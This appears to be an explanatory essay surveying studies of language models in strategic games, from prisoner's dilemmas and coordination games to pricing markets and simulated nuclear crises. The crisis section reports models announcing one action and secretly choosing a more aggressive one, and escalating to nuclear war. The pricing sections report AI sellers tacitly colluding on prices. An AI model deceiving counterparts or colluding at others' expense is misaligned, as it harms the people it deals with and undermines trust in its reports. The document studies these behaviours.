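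These rates aren't strictly comparable. Nine of the models, including the four most cooperative, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played each other. But the difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after an opponent had cooperated. Affonso's trial counts for the two groups also add up to more than the stated total.

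In other tests, models had more trouble coordinating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes language models as surprisingly poor at coordination, though it adds that newer reasoning models complicate that conclusion. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people in 18 games that each have two equilibria. People coordinated in 47–53% of pairings and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models in 44–56%. Several "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word, coordinated in only 17–33%. Each player had two actions, so random choices would succeed half the time. The dense models were therefore probably failing systematically, perhaps because each player chose the action for its preferred equilibrium. Affonso's models coordinated 62–85% of the time, perhaps because they had many rounds to work out how to do so.

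*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of the newest models studied this way. Each played copies of itself in two-player games with two to ten actions, and both scored above the Nash benchmark in nearly all of them. An equilibrium forecast would have underestimated their payoffs. Coordinating with a copy may be easier than coordinating with a different model, so the result may not hold for mixed groups. The researchers left both models out of the games for larger teams because of the cost. In the two-action team games, eight open models scored below the benchmark on coordination.

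### The last round

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but people cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds. The table shows three of the several patterns in Affonso's models. Its last two columns are averages over all rounds.

| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
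| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano played almost exactly as the theory forecasts, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only in round ten. Gemini's earlier cooperation makes sense for a player that expects the other to reciprocate, since the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect.

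Claude may have treated round ten like any other round, even though its drop to 57% looks like a weaker version of the same thing. At its usual rates, Claude would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. That share is plausible because some of the fixed opponents always defected. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives about 47%, far above the 0% that Affonso observed.

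Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake. A forecaster could try to model this by adding a fraction *w* of the other player's points to Claude's own. In the last round, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3*w*, compared with 5 for defecting. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5*w*, compared with 1 + *w* for defecting. Claude should therefore always cooperate if *w* is above 2/3, always defect if it is below 1/4, and cooperate only with defectors if it is in between. No value of *w* would make Claude cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. For that, Claude's payoffs would have to depend on the other player's earlier behavior, which a table of points doesn't show.

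### Steps of reasoning

Researchers have also fitted models of human behaviour, such as level-k, to AI. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models from 2024 play 15 games, 11 of them randomly generated, for 30 rounds each. Their estimates of the average level ranged from 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.13 for Llama 3.1 70B, similar to estimates for people.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the behavioural model fitted to the data and on how the game is set up. When Liu and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the same kind of data, Llama's average level was 0.75 and it fell from first place to third. Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised the level-k estimate for all six, while a discussion with an adviser of the same model type before playing lowered it for five. GPT-4o mini's estimate was 0.74 with neither,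 1.03 with the record and 0.30 with the discussion.

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fits a model that combines levels of reasoning with logit errors. A level-*k* player has precision γ*k*, so players who reason further also make fewer mistakes, and γ can differ from game to game. Of the 22 language models tested, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most of the 13 games, but smaller models matched or beat them in some. A level measured in one game is therefore an unreliable basis for forecasting play in another.

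A player's level might also stay the same when it ought to change. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Po Han Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under 360 combinations of size and settings. When the models had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, their guesses mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every setting of randomness. That is the highest guess left after two rounds of removing dominated guesses, rather than one of the usual level-k guesses, so the model may have stopped partway through the textbook argument.

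In Teo's other game, each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains but the giver loses 0.6, which makes giving nothing the dominant strategy. People tend to start by giving about half, and in the data Teo used, their contributions then fell by about 0.9 tokens each round. The Qwen models' average contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

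The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end, as the folk theorem would suggest. But when the prompt identified the final round, it kept giving as before in four of the five settings. Teo concludes that the models recall a style of play associated with a type of game and stick to it, rather than reasoning as the game proceeds. The Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024, and Teo's conclusion clearly doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Pro, which changed its behaviour in exactly the round where a player calculating its best move would.

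### Learning about an opponent

An equilibrium can also be the wrong forecast when the opponent isn't playing one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Some programs had a fixed habit, such as playing, nine times in ten, the move that beats the other player's last one. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's play. The Nash forecast gives each move a one-third probability in every round, and every alternative the researchers fitted predicted both people and language models better. Departing from the Nash forecast can be rational, because the best response to an opponent with a habit is to exploit it.

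Wang and colleagues investigated how the players did this by having an AI system write short programs that predict a player's next move. They then picked the simplest of the programs that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The program for people kept a count of the opponent's past moves. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a more detailed record. These three models found winning patterns sooner than people did, although people eventually won about as often. The fourth model, GPT-OSS 120B, won less often as the games went on.

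None of the chosen programs accounted for an opponent that was modelling the player, and all the players did worse against the opponents that adapted. The researchers stress that a program can predict a player well without working as the player does. They also studied only one game. Still, the program chosen for people predicted every language model significantly worse than the one chosen for that model, so data about people can't replace data about the AI in question.

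### Models forecasting each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models forecast their opponent's action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (full-scale nuclear war), but the models saw descriptions of the actions without the scores.

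On average, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's aggression. Nuclear threats begin at 125 on the scale and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, so an 85-point error near the bottom can separate a conventional action from a nuclear alert. The errors would be easier to judge if we knew how far off a forecaster would have been by assuming that the other side would repeat its last action.

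Deadlines caused the worst failures of prediction. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, and its median peak of escalation rose from 175 points to 900. The other models still expected restraint. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns and had a record of threatening more than it did. Gemini cited that record and forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In another, Claude was close to total victory one turn before the deadline and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

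Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule randomly replaced some actions with more extreme ones. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Nobody wrote down payoffs for these crises, so there is no equilibrium to compare with the results. But game theory gives a reason to distrust a forecast based on past restraint. A side that is about to lose has little left to protect by holding back, and after the last turn nobody can punish it. We can't be sure that deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, and each pair of models played only six games.

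### Prices and quantities

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied a market with four sellers, each run by a language model, over 200 rounds. A unit costs 1 to make. The one-round Nash price is 1.33, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.08 a round if all charge the Nash price and 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. The models knew their costs but not how demand depended on price, and they couldn't communicate. All were their developers' cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

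The table shows the last 50 rounds. Extra profit is 0% at the Nash price and 100% at the monopoly price.

| Who runs the four sellers | Average price | Extra profit | How the 20 runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 in between |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 far above the monopoly price |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 in between, 10 near Nash |
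| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 far above the monopoly price, 2 below cost |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 near monopoly profit, 7 in between, 10 near Nash |

GPT-5 nano's profit was low because its sellers usually charged so much that customers stayed away, not because they competed fiercely. The mixed market's average is close to the Nash forecast, but only half of its runs ended close to it.

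According to the folk theorem, high prices can be an equilibrium if sellers punish anyone who undercuts them, but punishment doesn't seem to be what kept prices high here. After round 30, Claude and Gemini lowered their prices after only about one in five new undercuts, so a rival could often have undercut them without being punished. Opening prices mattered a great deal. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the Nash profit.

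Results from markets with one model did not reliably predict results from markets with two. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did with copies of itself, while two Claude and two GPT-5 nano sellers earned slightly less than the Nash profit. However, with only 20 runs per market, no mixed market differed significantly from the average of its two single-model markets after correcting for seven comparisons. When Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, it did more than the other model to keep prices up but earned less.

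The information a model receives may matter as much as which model it is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* examined a market in which all customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers, so the Nash price is close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms ended up near the Nash price. Language models that set a price every round, using a full record that included the rival's prices, stayed above it. Language models that were given summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved close to it.

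These versions differed in several ways, so the researchers also changed one feature at a time in a related market. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the record lowered prices the most. Prices stayed high when the researchers asked for a probability for each price instead of a single price. Each version had only five runs, and the effects of changing the information varied widely between runs.

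Sellers can also compete by choosing how much to sell in what economists call a *Cournot* game, where the price falls as the total sold rises. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a repeated version in which a player choosing *x* gets *x*(15 − *x* − *y*) when the other chooses *y*. In the one-round equilibrium both choose 5 and each gets 25, so backward induction forecasts 5 in every round. If both choose 3.75, each gets about 28. The copies began at 5, but one then dropped to 4, the other followed, and by round five both were at 3.75. One rose to 4.5 in the second-to-last round, and in the last round one chose 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

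The instructions made a large difference. When Yao and colleagues told the models to maximise their profit for the current round only, play moved to the Nash equilibrium. In a bidding game, the models reached the best joint outcome after they were told that both would gain from low bids and that they should punish exploitation. Like Kang's experiments, this shows that a model can carry out a cooperative plan, not that it can find one. Cooperation also broke down in larger groups whose members saw only the total of everyone's choices, although they needed only that total to calculate their payoffs.

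### Wording and textbook games

Language models often play a game differently when its actions are renamed or it is described in another way, even if the payoffs stay the same. In theory, these changes should make no difference. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 set prices under two similar prompts. One stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. This difference changed the market outcome substantially.

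A short message can have a large effect too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four repeated games, each with six different framings. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with a one-sentence message before play.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on wording in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between "Cooperate" and "Defect" without reasoning first. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated with copies of themselves in all 50 rounds of every run, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The smaller Llama 3 8B nearly always defected.

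A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the *logit lens* technique estimates what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the estimate favoured defection through about the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end and dropped to 39% at the last layer. By changing the model's internal state along a single direction at one layer, the researchers could move that final probability anywhere from 0% to 92.5%. But when they used the same method to find the direction with new prompts, they got a different one that had little effect.

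Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the same late rise in the larger models they examined. They say the size of the drop after it matches how the models behave when reasoning step by step, but their table contradicts this. Llama 3 70B ended with the strongest leaning towards cooperation, at 82%, yet almost always defected when it reasoned step by step.

The models' choices depended on how the game was worded. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" in a neutral description, the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. Llama 3 8B, which had defected, cooperated about half the time when the researchers kept the same payoffs and action names but described the game as a neutral task.

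Four language models seem to have learned how to respond to famous games without gaining much general skill. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42%, Qwen 2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude instead that the models can play the equilibrium but that the word "Cooperate" gets in the way. If that were right, the models should have come close to an equilibrium more often in these games, where the word did not appear.

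Newer models may be different. Affonso labelled actions with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffled their order, and models' cooperation rates still differed by up to 70 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in round ten also happened with neutral labels, so loaded words can't explain it. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because Affonso's standard version used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a model could recognise the game from those alone.

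### From toy games to deployed agents

A deployed agent rarely gets a table of payoffs. It reads long documents, uses tools and deals with people who want different things from it, so a critic could reasonably say that its choices between J and F tell us little. Payne's results support this worry. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels, 60–70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Someone who had tested its honesty only at low stakes would have badly misjudged it. Affonso planned to test whether cover stories, goals and assigned personalities change the results, but didn't do so on a large scale.

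The objection is weaker for pricing, where a deployed agent might also read a table of past prices and return a number. Differences between models also appear in more realistic tasks. Affonso cites a study of AI shopping agents in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness tracker in 45% of purchases and GPT-5.1 chose it in 6%. Models may also differ in fewer ways than the variety of games suggests. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compared ten models in five games and found that two measures, roughly how competitive a model is and how much it trusts its opponent, captured 69% of the differences in their play.

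Simple games have been better at predicting the direction of an effect than which model will show it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Cournot game and Payne's crises, some models became less restrained when they knew the end was near. But the models that turned on their opponents differed between games. Google's Gemini 3 models did so in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5.2 did so in the crises, where Gemini 3 Flash twice failed to anticipate it.
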